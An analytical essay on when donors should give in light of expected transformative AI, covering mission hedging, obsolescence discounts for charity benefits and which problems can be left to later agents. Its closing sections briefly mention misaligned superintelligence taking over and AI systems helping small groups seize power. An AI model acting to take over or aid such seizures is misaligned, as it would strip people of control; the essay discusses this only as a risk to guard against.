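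Everything above also assumes that a donor's impact tracks their share of total spending. This holds if total good rises with the logarithm of total spending, as Cotton-Barratt supposed for problems of unknown difficulty. It also roughly fits contests such as elections, where one side's advertising cancels the other's, but it fits other causes badly. A poor family that receives cash is no worse off because another donor gave cash to a family in the next village. Reich names GiveDirectly, which makes such transfers, as a sensible baseline for donors who don't know what else to do. Berger adds that $40 billion a year is about what the US government cut from foreign aid in 2025, so the new donors could spend all of it replacing those cuts without having to find anything new to fund.

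In Manifund's example, the later pool is 500 times larger than today's. A dollar would have to lose 90% of its usefulness to cancel out the tenfold growth, and under the share assumption it loses 99.8%. Donors to causes that can absorb much more money can reasonably expect a smaller loss, provided the need still exists, but donors to AI safety research, where a few hundred people do most of the work, have less reason to expect one.

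### Returns that come when money is least useful

Crowding out and high returns tend to go together, since the AI boom that makes one donor rich makes the others rich too. So a donor again has to average the product of growth and usefulness, not each factor separately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two futures are equally likely. In one, her money grows 20-fold, but each dollar does only 2% as much good as a dollar today. In the other, her money doesn't grow, and each dollar does as much good as it does today. Average growth is then 10.5-fold, and a dollar does 51% as much good on average. Multiplying these averages would suggest that holding the money does about 5.4 times as much good as giving it now, but averaging the products gives only 0.7 times as much.

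Multiplying the averages: 10.5 × 0.51 = 5.4

Correct expectation: 0.5 × 20 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 1 × 1 = 0.7

By the first figure she should hold, but by the second, correct one she should spend. The difference between them is a covariance:

Expected value of (growth × usefulness) = average growth × average usefulness + covariance

where the covariance is positive if growth and usefulness tend to be high together and negative if one is high when the other is low. Here it is about −4.7.

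With these numbers, holding money is better than spending it now if a dollar during the boom is worth more than 5% of what it is worth today. The decision therefore depends on whether the figure is, say, 2% or 10%, and nobody can estimate it that precisely.

A donor has some control over the covariance, because she chooses what to invest in. Philanthropic advisers use the term "mission hedging" for picking investments that pay best in the futures where the donor's cause needs money most. The usual example is a funder of climate work who buys shares in oil companies. If the oil companies do well, the climate is probably in worse shape, and she will have more to spend on it. She may accept a lower average return in exchange.

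In the two invented futures, she might instead buy an asset that triples in value if AI disappoints and stays flat in the boom. Its average growth is only 2, compared with 10.5 for the AI shares. But its expected good is 0.5 × 1 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 3 × 1 = 1.51, which is more than twice that of the AI shares and enough to make holding better than spending. If she agreed with MacAskill that money can do the most during the explosion, she might think that a dollar in the boom does three times as much good as a dollar today. The expected good of the AI shares would then be 0.5 × 20 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 × 1 = 30.5, and multiplying their average growth by the average good per dollar would understate it at 10.5 × 2 = 21.

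So AI shares are an excellent mission hedge for someone who accepts MacAskill's premises about hiring and bargains, but the wrong thing to hold for anyone who thinks money will be nearly useless by the time of the intelligence explosion, even if the shares rise a lot.

Mission hedging can also worsen the problem it is meant to insure against. Zvi, quoted in a comment on the forum copy of Manifund's post, complains that investing in AI if anything speeds it up. The size of that effect depends on how the donor invests. Buying existing shares from another investor gives the company no money, though it may push up the share price and so make capital a bit cheaper to raise. Investing in a new funding round directly funds AI development.

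### Whether AGI is a deadline

In the same passage Zvi calls MacAskill's position "bonkers". He argues that by the time a donor would give the money away, either she will be dead, humanity will have collectively lost, or things will be going well, and then funding will be abundant and the best chances to influence the outcome will have passed. He would spend as fast as possible on making the intelligence explosion go well, though he allows some hedging across different futures.

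Zvi's list leaves out the middle period that MacAskill is counting on, when AI labour is plentiful and the outcome is still undecided. They could settle much of their dispute by stating how likely they think such a period is and how long it would last. A prepared foundation would have time to act if it lasted three years, but Zvi would be right in practice if it lasted only three months.

Manifund doubts that people will have much influence left by the time of an intelligence explosion. MacAskill has suggested that a donor could let an aligned AI, one that reliably does what its users intend, run her foundation. Manifund replies that waiting for better AI and then giving it hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment sounds like letting AI take over. A donor can't safely hand over her foundation until somebody has solved enough of the alignment problem to build an aligned AI, so money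 held until then can't pay for that part of the work. It could still pay for work on later problems, such as biodefence or designing new institutions. A donor who accepts the objection might therefore fund alignment early and hold only the money she intends for other purposes.

Carol N, who posted the reply on the forum, traces some of the disagreement to values. She says MacAskill is relatively less concerned with survival than Zvi because he thinks futures in which humanity survives differ enormously in how good they are. Another commenter, Denkenberger, points out that some disaster preparation takes a long time, such as growing crops under simulated nuclear-winter conditions and building pilot factories. He expects the risk of nuclear war and pandemics to be much higher close to AGI, so this work has to be finished before AGI arrives.

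### What money is worth after AGI

A donor who waits may wait too long, or may choose to wait until the transition is over. By then, her money could have lost its power. AI systems might escape human control, or a war over AI might destroy the institutions that keep track of who owns what. Whoever controls the most powerful systems might run a planned economy, redistribute wealth, or give resources to the people they favour. Money could still exist in any of these outcomes, but the amount a person had before the transition would be a poor guide to what she has afterwards.

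On the other hand, prices are likely to survive wherever many separate parties still trade with each other. Even an immensely rich civilisation has to allocate finite resources, and if there is no sharp break, the simplest guess is that people who own things now will go on owning them. Owning capital might even matter more than it does now. Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford, argued on Forethought's *ForeCast* in March 2026 that full automation makes capital and labour gross substitutes, which means that machines can replace workers so easily that, as machines accumulate, a growing share of income goes to their owners. He expects inheritance and family dynasties to become far more important as a result. A philanthropist who entered such an economy without capital would find it very hard to earn any.

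If ownership does carry over, a saver could satisfy her own wants very cheaply. But an altruist cares about how society as a whole uses its resources, and to influence that she would have to compete with all the other wealth that people had kept. World wealth is around $500 trillion, so $1 million is about 2 parts in a billion. At present, she would be competing with only billions of dollars to influence how AI develops.

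We can compare the options using illustrative guesses. Suppose that spending an extra $10 billion on AI safety before the transition lowers the risk of losing the whole future by one percentage point. Then $1 million lowers it by about one in a million. Suppose also that an altruist who saves her money until after the transition can secure ten times as much of the future's value as her share of world wealth implies, because few people will want what she wants and she can trade with the rest. For example, someone who only cares about Earth might give up a claim on distant galaxies. Saving $1 million then secures about 20 billionths of the future's value, so spending it before the transition does 50 times as much good.

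The result depends heavily on how much her savings outgrow the world economy. If her share of world wealth grows tenfold, the advantage of early spending shrinks from 50-fold to fivefold. If it grows a hundredfold, holding comes out ahead by two to one, before accounting for the chance of losing the money. A tenfold return doesn't help her if the world has also become ten times richer. The comparison leaves out the intelligence explosion, when she might have both the higher returns and some chance of affecting the outcome.

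Writing in Asterisk, Reich gives a different reason not to wait. If AGI brings abundant material goods within 10 or 20 years, fewer causes may need philanthropy, so people who believe in that future ought to give much faster now. MacAskill and Davidson list worse giving opportunities in a richer world among the considerations against their own view. This consideration matters most for a donor who wants to relieve poverty, because her money may no longer be needed, while a donor who wants to influence how people govern the new technology could have more to do.

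### Hiring AI instead of people

Good organisations, as well as money, are currently in short supply. Ransohoff calculates that $50 billion a year would fund about 5,000 organisations the size of the Institute for Progress, a think tank with a budget of about $10 million, and says that nowhere near that many good organisations exist. This supports MacAskill's position. If several large donors followed Manifund's advice and tried to spend 30–50% of their money by the end of 2029, they would soon be bidding for the same few people, and the value of each additional dollar would fall quickly.

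Reich says that the wealthy people he has met in Silicon Valley want to give effectively, to spend everything within their lifetimes and to avoid employing a large staff. In his experience, they can usually manage only two of the three. AI workers good enough to replace people would remove the conflict, because a small foundation could rent the equivalent of a thousand analysts for a year.

Manifund replies that AI can already do many of the tasks involved, and that it would be better to start using AI for good causes at scale while people still have some control over it. AI may still be better at the work later, but its current abilities mean that a donor needn't choose between today's human staff and a fully automated foundation in 2030.

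MacAskill has a more serious worry of his own, that growing a philanthropic organisation well may require learning from the world step by step, which more thinking can't speed up. If a programme's effect on children's schooling takes three years to appear, a foundation has to wait three years to measure it, however many analysts it employs. Anyone who wants to run such a programme at scale in 2030 should already be running a small one. Other work depends much less on this sort of feedback, such as a mathematical proof or a fix for a software vulnerability, which can often be checked as soon as it is finished.

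Most of MacAskill and Davidson's examples of what a donor could buy are of that quicker kind. In what they call "differential intellectual development", a donor directs AI researchers towards fields that would otherwise fall behind. They mention biodefence, information security and interpretability (working out how an AI system works inside), along with armchair subjects such as population ethics and social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. The armchair subjects suit the proposal best, because they are neglected and need no laboratories. Biodefence fits less well, because although an AI can design a vaccine quickly, somebody still has to test it on people and build the factory.

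### Bargains for those who adapt fast

When cognitive labour becomes abundant, research, legal advice and software should become cheap, while land, energy and permission from the authorities might not. MacAskill and Davidson think that the patent system will stop making sense in such a world, presumably because an invention that an AI could produce in an afternoon wouldn't justify a long monopoly. They also worry that only a small elite will be able to get superintelligent medical, financial and strategic advice. Paying for wider access could be one of the cheap opportunities they expect.

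If AI lets philanthropic money buy more, the benefit to one donor depends heavily on whether other donors' money also buys more. Suppose AI makes every philanthropic dollar buy 100 times as much. If good rises with the logarithm of what all donors buy together, the value of one more dollar doesn't change, because the 100-fold increase applies both to that dollar and to the total it adds to. In that case, a donor gains only if she can buy at the new prices before other donors do.

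The proposal therefore works only if the donor is quicker than a large institution. A donor who has kept most of her money unspent, made few grants and employed hardly anyone may not be any quicker. The forthcoming fortunes in Ransohoff's table also belong largely to people who build AI for a living, and they seem unlikely to be slow to notice what it can do. Forethought also mentions that overspending could attract grifters or distort a field, and both dangers get worse when a donor has to decide quickly.

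### Patient philanthropy and changes of heart

Investing now to give much later is an old idea. Founders Pledge's *Investing to give* report describes how Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia on the condition that they invest the money and not spend it for 200 years. By 1990 Boston had $5 million and Philadelphia had $2.3 million. People now call this approach patient philanthropy. The usual argument for it is that most people would rather have things sooner, so markets pay interest to anyone willing to wait, and a donor who cares as much about people in 2100 as about people today can collect that interest for the people in 2100.

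The prospect of a transition makes the long version much less attractive, because a plan that needs 50 years of stable property rights and functioning stock markets has to last through the intelligence explosion to pay off. MacAskill proposes a short version, in which the donor stops waiting by a set date. This helps with one of the oldest objections to patience, that a donor's values may change before she gives. Value drift adds to the yearly chance of losing the use of the money, and a yearly chance of about 6% would cancel a return of 6.68%.

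A sudden fortune could raise that chance. Someone who meant to give away $1 billion may feel differently about $30 billion, particularly if the people around her are spending theirs on luxuries. She may also learn something that gives her good reason to think her cause is less important. It is hard for others to tell this kind of learning from drift, and a commitment strict enough to prevent drift will also make it harder for her to act on what she has learned.

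MacAskill and Davidson suggest that donors bind themselves by irrevocably giving their money to independent foundations with fixed constitutions. American donors can already bind themselves less tightly with a donor-advised fund, an account from which the donor recommends grants. She gets the whole tax deduction when she pays in and can't take the money back to spend on herself. Reich calls these funds a scandal in Asterisk, because the law doesn't require them to pay anything out and the firms that run them earn fees on whatever stays invested. Berger is less troubled because he believes they pay out around 20% a year on average, far more than private foundations do. Reich replies that, even with that average, money can sit in some accounts for a lifetime.

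The foundation that MacAskill describes would need stricter rules than a donor-advised fund about whether and when to give, but its trustees would have to be free to decide what to fund in a world that nobody can now describe. A purpose such as "improve global health" might be pointless by 2035, and "do the most good" hardly constrains anyone. Perhaps the best compromise is to fix the final spending date and the people who choose what to fund, and keep the purpose fairly broad. The outcome would then depend heavily on choosing the right people. Franklin's two cities began with the same sum and the same 200-year condition, and one finished with more than twice as much as the other.

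### Small donors, and spending that makes later giving better

MacAskill considers the case for waiting much weaker for small donors. The most likely reason is that diminishing returns hardly affect them. Someone with $10,000 can put all of it into the best opportunity she finds, which a donor with $10 billion can't do. Small donors also can't negotiate a bargain during the explosion or set up a foundation with its own constitution.

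MacAskill thinks that, even for large donors, the best option will often look like spending now in ways that let them give more, and more effectively, at the crucial time. In the episode, as Manifund quotes him, he distinguishes this from ordinary donations and from investing to donate more later. Such spending could include training grantmakers, founding an organisation that can expand when AI labour arrives, or recruiting other donors. An older post, *Giving Now Currently Seems to Beat Giving Later*, used recruitment as an argument against investing at all, because money spent persuading others to donate could bring in more than the stock market would. That seems less plausible if the market really does return 10 to 100 times, unless the recruits hold AI shares too.

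Manifund thinks that ordinary donations and capacity-building overlap a lot, because a grant to a young charity helps people now and also starts the slow work of building an organisation. The journalist Kelsey Piper reports the same view from a donor named Wise, who gives away half her household's income every year. Wise says that supporting charities that test promising programmes changes which giving opportunities will exist later.

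If they are right, the gap between 5% and 30–50% depends partly on how many present grants also build capacity. Both sides have given examples of such grants, but neither has counted them. MacAskill estimates that the good opportunities available now could absorb perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Manifund answers that spending on the 2026 US election alone will reach $20 billion, that 2028 will probably cost a lot more, and that having wise leaders in office during the explosion would be extremely valuable. Donors can't postpone funding an election, but a donor's share of the total spending also matters, and $300 million would be 1.5% of that $20 billion. That is not much more than the 1% share that Manifund dismisses as a drop in the bucket when it discusses waiting.

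## Work meant to pay off before the transition

Even donors who save most of their giving budget for later give some of it now, and many small donors give all of it now. Much of this money goes to ordinary charity, such as medicine for children or campaigns for farm animals. Some of that work helps within months and some takes decades, which matters to anyone who expects a transition.

### The obsolescence discount

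An obsolescence discount is a yearly reduction in an intervention's expected benefit for the chance that the world changes and the intervention stops working. If that chance is h each year and the first year's benefit is safe, then

Expected benefit = b1 + b2 × (1 − h) + b3 × (1 − h)² + …

where b1, b2 and b3 are the benefits intended for the first, second and third years. One unit a year for 37 years adds up to 37 units without a discount. If h is 10%, the sum is (1 − 0.9^37) / 0.1, or about 9.8 units. Even a project that lasted forever would be worth only 10.

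| Yearly chance of obsolescence | Benefit lasts 5 years | Benefit lasts 15 years | Benefit lasts 37 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 15 | 37 |
| 1.4% | 4.9 | 13.6 | 29.0 |
| 4% | 4.6 | 11.4 | 19.5 |
| 10% | 4.1 | 7.9 | 9.8 |
| 20% | 3.4 | 4.8 | 5.0 |

At a 10% discount, the five-year project keeps more than four fifths of its value and the 37-year project keeps about a quarter. The discount can therefore change which project is better. Suppose a donor can fund either the 37-year project or one that does 12 units of good this year and nothing afterwards. The long project is three times as good without the discount but worse with it. A 10% discount also halves the value of a project that needs seven years before it helps anyone.

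Forecasts give a rough idea of h. A median arrival date six years away, like the Metaculus forecast for October 2032, corresponds to about 11% a year, and a median of 2050 to about 3%. But the real risk probably varies from year to year, and a charity's work won't necessarily become useless on the day AGI arrives.

### How long a promise about hens lasts

Saulius Šimčikas estimated how much good the animal charity Anima International does per dollar in Poland, where part of its work is getting food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. To work out how long a company's pledge helps, he drew three curves over future years: the company's cage-free share with the pledge, its share if nobody had ever campaigned professionally, and the chance that the pledge still matters at all. The benefit in each year is

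(share with the pledge − share without it) × chance that the pledge still matters

and adding up the years gives the pledge's "years of impact".

His third curve fell slowly. He explains in the comments on *Cost effectiveness of Anima International Poland* that he relied on forecasts that people would slaughter about as many chickens for meat in 2052 as now, and 12% as many in 2122. Reforms tend to last in ordinary times. A commenter there cites an analysis of more than 800 policies that American states decided in close referendums. It found that passing a policy made it over 40 percentage points more likely to be in force 20, 40 or even 100 years later. But none of those states went through anything like the transition.

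Anima International asked Lizka and Ben_West for advice, and they redrew the curve to allow for AI. The median time for which a pledge stays relevant fell from 37 years to 9. They seem to have used a constant discount of 10% a year, which gives a median of between six and seven years and an average of about nine, so the 9 may be an average. They called the new curve oversimplified but felt fairly strongly that advocates should use some discount of this kind. Neither of them worked on animal welfare, and they spent nearly three days on the project.

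They expect little about the world to be the same by 2035, so their main advice was to discount future benefits heavily. One crude way to do this is to ignore all benefits after ten years. For a benefit that starts immediately, this gives almost the same result as a 10% annual discount, with the 37-year project worth 10 units under the cut-off and 9.8 under the discount. For work that starts helping only after ten years, such as some research on wild animals, the cut-off leaves no value, while the 10% discount leaves about a third.

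The review was sceptical of campaigns against harmful uses of AI on farms, because lobbying for regulation takes years. It was more positive about using AI to help existing campaigns, for instance by checking whether companies keep their promises. Lizka and Ben_West weren't sure how much discounting would change advocates' priorities, and concluded that the field didn't yet need radical changes.

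Lewis Bollard, who makes grants for farm animal welfare, questioned whether the later benefits of a McDonald's cage-free pledge are close to zero. He listed six possible situations in 2050. The pledge is irrelevant if no physical humans are left, if food has changed completely, or if people no longer want McDonald's. It still matters if McDonald's survives a radical change, if AGI turns out to be about as important as the internet, or if there is no AGI. Bollard didn't think the first three were obviously more likely than the last three.

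West replied that advocates shouldn't assume the pledge keeps its value by default. He said companies already use a 40% rise in egg prices as an excuse to drop such pledges, and he was confident that the overthrow of the whole economic order would give them a stronger one. He also thought that in a world where McDonald's runs without people, something more profitable than battery cages would soon emerge, and that it might be even crueller. Dickens, who built the 2021 spending model, agreed with Bollard that the discount shouldn't go all the way to zero, but he put the probability of no AGI at only about 15% and gave very little probability to the other two favourable situations.

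If the pledge has a 50% chance of mattering in 2050, the average discount over the 25 years from 2025 is 2.7% a year, and the 37-year project is worth about 24 units. With Dickens's odds, the discount is about 7% a year and the project is worth about 13 units. So 10% a year may be too high even for someone who is pessimistic about the pledge.

### Large stakes and small chances

Lizka and Ben_West would count benefits after the transition only if someone can give a concrete reason to expect them. One objection is that the world after the transition might contain vastly more farms than exist now. Training today's AI models to oppose factory farming probably won't affect that world, but even a tiny chance that it does could be worth more than anything a campaign achieves by 2030.

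They reject this argument because an action whose effects nobody understands could just as easily do harm. Let V be the size of the stakes, p the chance of helping and q the chance of doing equal harm.

Expected value = (p − q) × V

If p and q are both one in a million, the expected value is zero however large V is. West gives an example of how a well-meant principle could backfire. The Universal Declaration of the Rights of Mother Earth gives all beings the right not to have their genetic structure modified in ways that threaten their integrity. He thinks that making this right permanent would stop people from engineering farmed animals to feel less pain.

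Their argument depends on p and q being about equal. If V is a trillion animals and p is larger than q by one in a billion, the action helps a thousand animals in expectation, and a strict maximiser of expected value can't round that benefit to zero. But she needs evidence that p is larger than q, and the size of V provides none. Large stakes would count in full if there were good evidence about the direction of an effect, and Lizka and Ben_West want researchers to look for such cases.

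### Fast and slow interventions

The same problem arises for charities that help people. *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending decisions* (Cook, 2022) distinguishes fast interventions, which help immediately and have little effect afterwards, from slow ones, which go on helping for many years. Pain medicine is fast. So is paying people to eat fewer animal products, if they return to their old diet when the payments stop. Improving someone's education is slow because it raises her earnings later. Changing an animal welfare law is also slow.

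Some health programmes also work quickly. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) describes a grant to add iron to wheat flour in India, at about $0.17 per person per year. The added iron should reduce anaemia while people are eating the flour, so a donor can value this benefit without assuming anything about 2040.

Cook thinks most of the best interventions for people and animals alive today are slow. He says it would be a suspicious coincidence if the interventions that do the most good over all years also did the most in their first year. A donor who knew that AGI was a year away, and that slow interventions would achieve nothing after it arrived, should therefore fund different work.

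His illustrative model shows how near AGI has to be. In one example, the best fast intervention does five times as much good as the best slow one in the first year, but only a quarter as much in the long run. If the slow one does 1 unit in its first year, the fast one does 5 and the slow one eventually does 20. A benefit that fades by 5% a year gives that total. With an added yearly chance h of obsolescence, the slow intervention is worth

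1 / (1 − 0.95 × (1 − h))

At 10% a year, slow work is worth 6.9 units, so it is still better than fast work. At 20% it is worth 4.2, and fast work is better. The two are equal at about 16% a year, which gives an even chance of the transition coming within four years. This compares only the first dollar spent on each. With diminishing returns, a large funder would buy some of both at any of these rates, and in Cook's model money shifts gradually towards fast work as timelines shorten.

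He also suggests that funders prepare for a warning. If they learned that AGI was about a year away, they could spend all their remaining money on fast interventions, provided they had already built the organisations to carry them out. The warning would have to be fairly reliable. With the numbers above, fast work gives 5 units either way, while slow work gives 1 unit if AGI arrives in a year and 20 if the warning is false and AGI is still far off. A funder should therefore switch only if she is at least 79% confident in the warning. That threshold is lower if a false warning means AGI arrives only a few years later.

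Jackson Wagner commented on Cook's post that a funder who expects AGI imminently and rushes money into quick welfare gains, without trying to influence what is coming, almost seemed like a parody. *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?* (ScienceMon, 2025) quotes the remark. Cook replied that dumping money at the last minute was indeed a bit silly, but that spending faster and saving less still seemed reasonable. Spending faster also avoids having to find good uses for a whole fortune in twelve months.

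For animals, Harris (2025), in *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon*, describes the equivalent strategy as optimising harder for immediate results. He warns that this would mean changing current work, since many corporate campaigns take three to five years to make a difference. His example of fast work is the Shrimp Welfare Project, which helps shrimp farmers adopt more humane slaughter. Vasco Grilo, commenting on the review by Lizka and Ben_West, estimated that a donation to the project starts helping after about 19 months, with a year to reach an agreement and seven months to get a stunning machine running. If each machine's benefit then lasts ten years, 16% of the value comes more than ten years after the donation and 66% comes more than five years after it, so even this project is too slow for someone who expects the transition very soon.

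### When a slow project is still better

Some animal advocates reply that transformative AI doesn't settle the choice. Few people are more than 90% sure that the relevant parts of the world will change within ten years, so a slow project with a large enough payoff can still be the better one. Suppose a fast project does F units of good for certain and a slow one does S units if it stays relevant, which has probability q. The slow project is better if

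q × S > F, or S / F > 1 / q

A slow project with a 10% chance of staying relevant would have to do ten times as much good as a fast one, if it did stay relevant, to break even. Advocates have suggested that five times would be enough, but that is the break-even point for a 20% chance. At 10%, it would make the slow project only half as good as the fast one.

The reply's stronger point is that long projects were already risky. Research on wild animal welfare might need steady funding, political stability, working democratic institutions, human influence over nature, and environmental policymaking to last for 15 years. If each of the five has an independent 97% chance of lasting through any given year (an invented figure), the chance that all five last is 0.97^75, or about 10%. Even without considering AI, then, the project has to promise about ten times as much good as a fast alternative.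 An extra 5% yearly chance of a disruptive transition raises the multiple to about 21. With these figures, AI changes the decision only for slow projects that promise between 10 and 21 times as much good as the fast alternative.

Fast projects also let donors see sooner whether their money worked. But a young research field may be hard to restart if its funding disappears, which gives a large funder a reason to keep it going with small grants. If S already includes the value of keeping the field going, the funder has to be careful not to count it twice. A donor may also prefer fast work because she dislikes backing something that will probably make no difference. This attitude, called difference-making risk aversion, is a separate reason from the sum above.

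### Discounting income and discounting lives

GiveWell, a charity evaluator, has used something like an obsolescence discount. According to *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines*, a critique from October 2022, GiveWell then discounted future benefits by 4% a year. Of this, 1.7 percentage points were for people becoming richer, 0.9 for non-monetary benefits that compound, and 1.4 for "temporal uncertainty", the chance that an event such as a catastrophe or a major economic change would prevent the benefits. At 1.4% a year, such an event has a 50% chance of happening within 49 years.

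The critique argued that this was far too low for anyone who took AI forecasts seriously. It used the researcher Ajeya Cotra's forecast of a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2040, which comes to about 3.8% a year. Allowing for other disruptions, it raised the total discount to 7%, which reduced the estimated cost-effectiveness of deworming charities by 45–46%. At 5%, the reduction was 19%. Sanjay Joshi of SoGive, which analyses charities, tentatively recommended 4.8%, mostly because of catastrophic risks. *A review of GiveWell's discount rate* spent less time on temporal uncertainty, partly because progress there seemed likely to be harder.

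Deworming is so sensitive because most of its estimated benefit is higher earnings many years after the treatment. If AI ends poverty first, the extra earnings will hardly matter. A child whose life is saved, by contrast, goes on living if the transition goes well. As a commenter on the 2022 critique pointed out, a donor should discount a saved life mainly for the risk of extinction or global catastrophe, and AI might make that life longer.

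Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the child would live another 70 years, that the transition has a 10% chance of arriving in each year, and that it has a 20% chance of killing everyone when it does. Applying the full 10% discount credits the donor with only 10 years of life. But the child loses her later years only if the transition kills her, so the right figure is

0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 10 = 58 years

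Using a single discount for both income and lives would therefore undervalue life-saving work by a factor of nearly six. The figure of 58 assumes that life after the transition is at least as good as it is now, which someone who expects widespread misery would dispute.

### Whether later wealth will solve the problem

ScienceMon, a biologist who has pledged to give part of his income, argues that the best and worst outcomes of superintelligence are both reasons to give to global health now. He won't be alive to help anyone in 2040 if it goes very badly, and nobody will need his help as much if it goes very well. Coefficient Giving, like Reich, thinks a good outcome could reduce the need for such giving. It therefore treats a higher chance of that outcome, or an earlier date for it, as a reason to spend a fixed global health budget faster.

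However, Coefficient Giving's *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) gives AI as only a secondary reason for scaling up its giving. The main reason is that it expects other donors to bring much more money later. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) attributes its own growth to more staff, larger grants, aid cuts and expected donations, and doesn't mention AI. Neither announcement gives a yearly discount for obsolescence. Among evaluators of animal charities, Šimčikas found that Animal Charity Evaluators applied a discount of 4% a year to a cage-free campaign in Turkey, and that estimates by Ambitious Impact, which starts new charities, implied only 8.8 years of benefit for a cage-free campaign in the Middle East. He doesn't say that either organization chose its figure with AI in mind.

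In *Coefficient Giving RFP*, a call for research proposals, Mousa (2026) says explosive growth could make it technically possible to end poverty quickly, but wouldn't guarantee how the gains are distributed. Poor countries could lose out if factories move back to rich ones and AI does the remote work their people now sell abroad. New medicines would still need approval and delivery. If such delays last for years, ordinary health programmes in the poorest places will stay useful for longer than AI forecasts suggest, and should be discounted less.

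Wealth alone may not end factory farming either. Michael St Jules suggested that automation could make consumers so rich that they no longer notice the extra cost of cage-free eggs, or let advocates who invested in AI pay farms to switch. On Šimčikas's curves, the cage-free share without the pledge would then rise to match the share with it, and today's campaign would get credit only for the years before that. But Šimčikas also observes that even rich countries, where people could already afford to treat farmed animals better, have probably made no progress for species that lack focused advocacy, such as ducks and sheep.

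Even if growth solves both problems, it can't help those who die first. More than four million young children die each year in low- and lower-middle-income countries, according to GiveWell. If abundance were ten years away and that rate didn't change, over 40 million would die before it came, most of them from preventable causes. Hens on egg farms live only a year or two, and many generations of them would live in cages during that time. A donor who expects abundance has less reason to raise incomes in 2045, but just as much reason to prevent a death or a hen's year in a cage in 2027.

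Of the strategies Harris lists for animal advocates, he is nevertheless least optimistic about seeking immediate results. He worries that if all advocates turn to quick improvements, people will be less likely to abolish factory farming before transformative AI arrives. He thinks abolishing it would matter far more in the long run than the suffering advocates could prevent in the next few years.

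## Work meant to outlast the transition, and what can be left until later

Harris was wary of quick results because he thinks the long run matters more. But even a problem that matters enormously in the long run can be worth leaving alone for now. If people or AI systems will later be much better at solving it, work done today may add nothing to what they would do anyway.

### The deferral argument

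The argument for leaving a problem until later has three premises:

1. Later agents, whether people or AI systems, will be wiser or more capable than people are now.
2. They will still be able to do something about the problem.
3. They will want to.

If all three hold, someone will solve the problem whether or not anybody works on it today. The economist Robin Hanson applied similar reasoning to AI risk itself in AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He said that people would know more about the problem later and that money spent on it now could be used elsewhere, so anyone who wants to spend it now needs a compelling reason.

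A more recent version holds that the only thing to work on now is aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. If it is misaligned, it will take over and no other problem will matter, while if it is aligned, it can solve the other problems. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse reject this argument as a general rule but accept it for some problems. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, searching for drugs by hand today helps only the patients who need them before then.

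Suppose a project today would solve a problem worth V with probability p. Then

Value of working now = p × V × (1 − chance that later agents would solve it anyway)

If each premise has a 90% chance of holding, given the ones before it, later agents solve the problem 73% of the time and today's project keeps 27% of its value. At 99% each, it keeps only 3%. So three premises that all sound very likely can still leave a good deal for people to do now. (The formula assumes that the project is equally likely to work in the cases where later agents fail. If they fail because the problem is unusually hard, it probably isn't.)

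Hanson was right that people would learn more. As MacAskill and Moorhouse point out, the best language models in 2019 were barely coherent. But someone could repeat Hanson's argument for waiting every year until it was too late, so anyone who relies on it should also say when they would stop waiting.

### Wiser, able and willing

Later agents will almost certainly have more knowledge and better tools, but they may have much less time. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the last century's events compressed into ten years, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that even a 24-hour limit would have led to a decision "filled with far more risks". AI advisers could help, but procurement rules or privacy concerns may keep them out of government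 offices, and politicians may ignore advice they dislike, as they do now.

Extra time to think might not be enough to prevent serious mistakes either. According to *The Long (Self-)Correction*, humans have no workable moral framework, are bad at philosophy and long-range strategy, and don't realise how bad they are. If so, people may still make such mistakes even when aligned AI systems sincerely help them think.

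The second premise fails when an opportunity closes early. Treaties take years to negotiate. Politicians and chief executives usually stay in office for years too, so many of the people in charge during a short explosion will already have their jobs when it starts.

Other opportunities depend on nobody knowing who will win. The United States and China could agree now that whichever reaches superintelligence first will share the benefits and respect the other's sovereignty. MacAskill and Moorhouse think both might accept, because a country would rather be sure of 20% of the world's resources than have a 20% chance of all of them. Here is an invented case in which each country values resources by their square root, and the deal gives it a share equal to its chance of winning:

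| | Chance of winning | Expected value with no deal | Value of the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country ahead | 80% | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Country behind | 20% | 0.20 | 0.45 |

Both sides gain by signing before the race ends. Once the leading country has won, it gets 1 without the deal and 0.89 with it, so it has no reason to sign. A government that valued resources in direct proportion to their amount would gain nothing from the deal even before the race ends. The deal is also only worth having if it binds the winner, which is difficult when the winner is by far the strongest power on Earth.

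The third premise fails when the people in charge benefit from the problem. A small group might use moderately capable AI to take over a country or an AI company. The group would then control the superintelligence that came later, and nobody else could use that system to restore the balance of power. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come before AI takeover, since AI systems can seize power more easily if they are helping humans who already have some.

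Some work done now makes it safer to leave other work until later. People can collect the data that specialised AI systems will need, write well-defined research questions for them, and remove the rules that keep officials from using these systems. During an intelligence explosion, getting good AI help a few months earlier could be very valuable.

### Four problems

Some alignment research can be left until later. Capable AI systems could do much of the work of aligning still more capable ones, and they would do it with information about what those systems look like, which helps with the problem of nearsightedness that Ord raises. But this works only if the systems doing the research are trustworthy. If they aren't, there may be no later agents able to fix the mistake. So a donor can defer research on very advanced systems, but work on the systems that will do that research has to come first.

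Preventing AI-enabled seizures of power is the clearest case for acting now, because the danger comes early and whoever seizes power will have the means and motive to stop anyone from reversing it. Almost everyone in the United States might now agree that no small group should be able to take over the government, but as it becomes clearer who stands to gain, those people will resist restrictions. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries and keeping frontier AI available to many parties. Other measures could backfire. Better surveillance, for example, might catch people plotting a coup, but it would also help a government identify dissenters.

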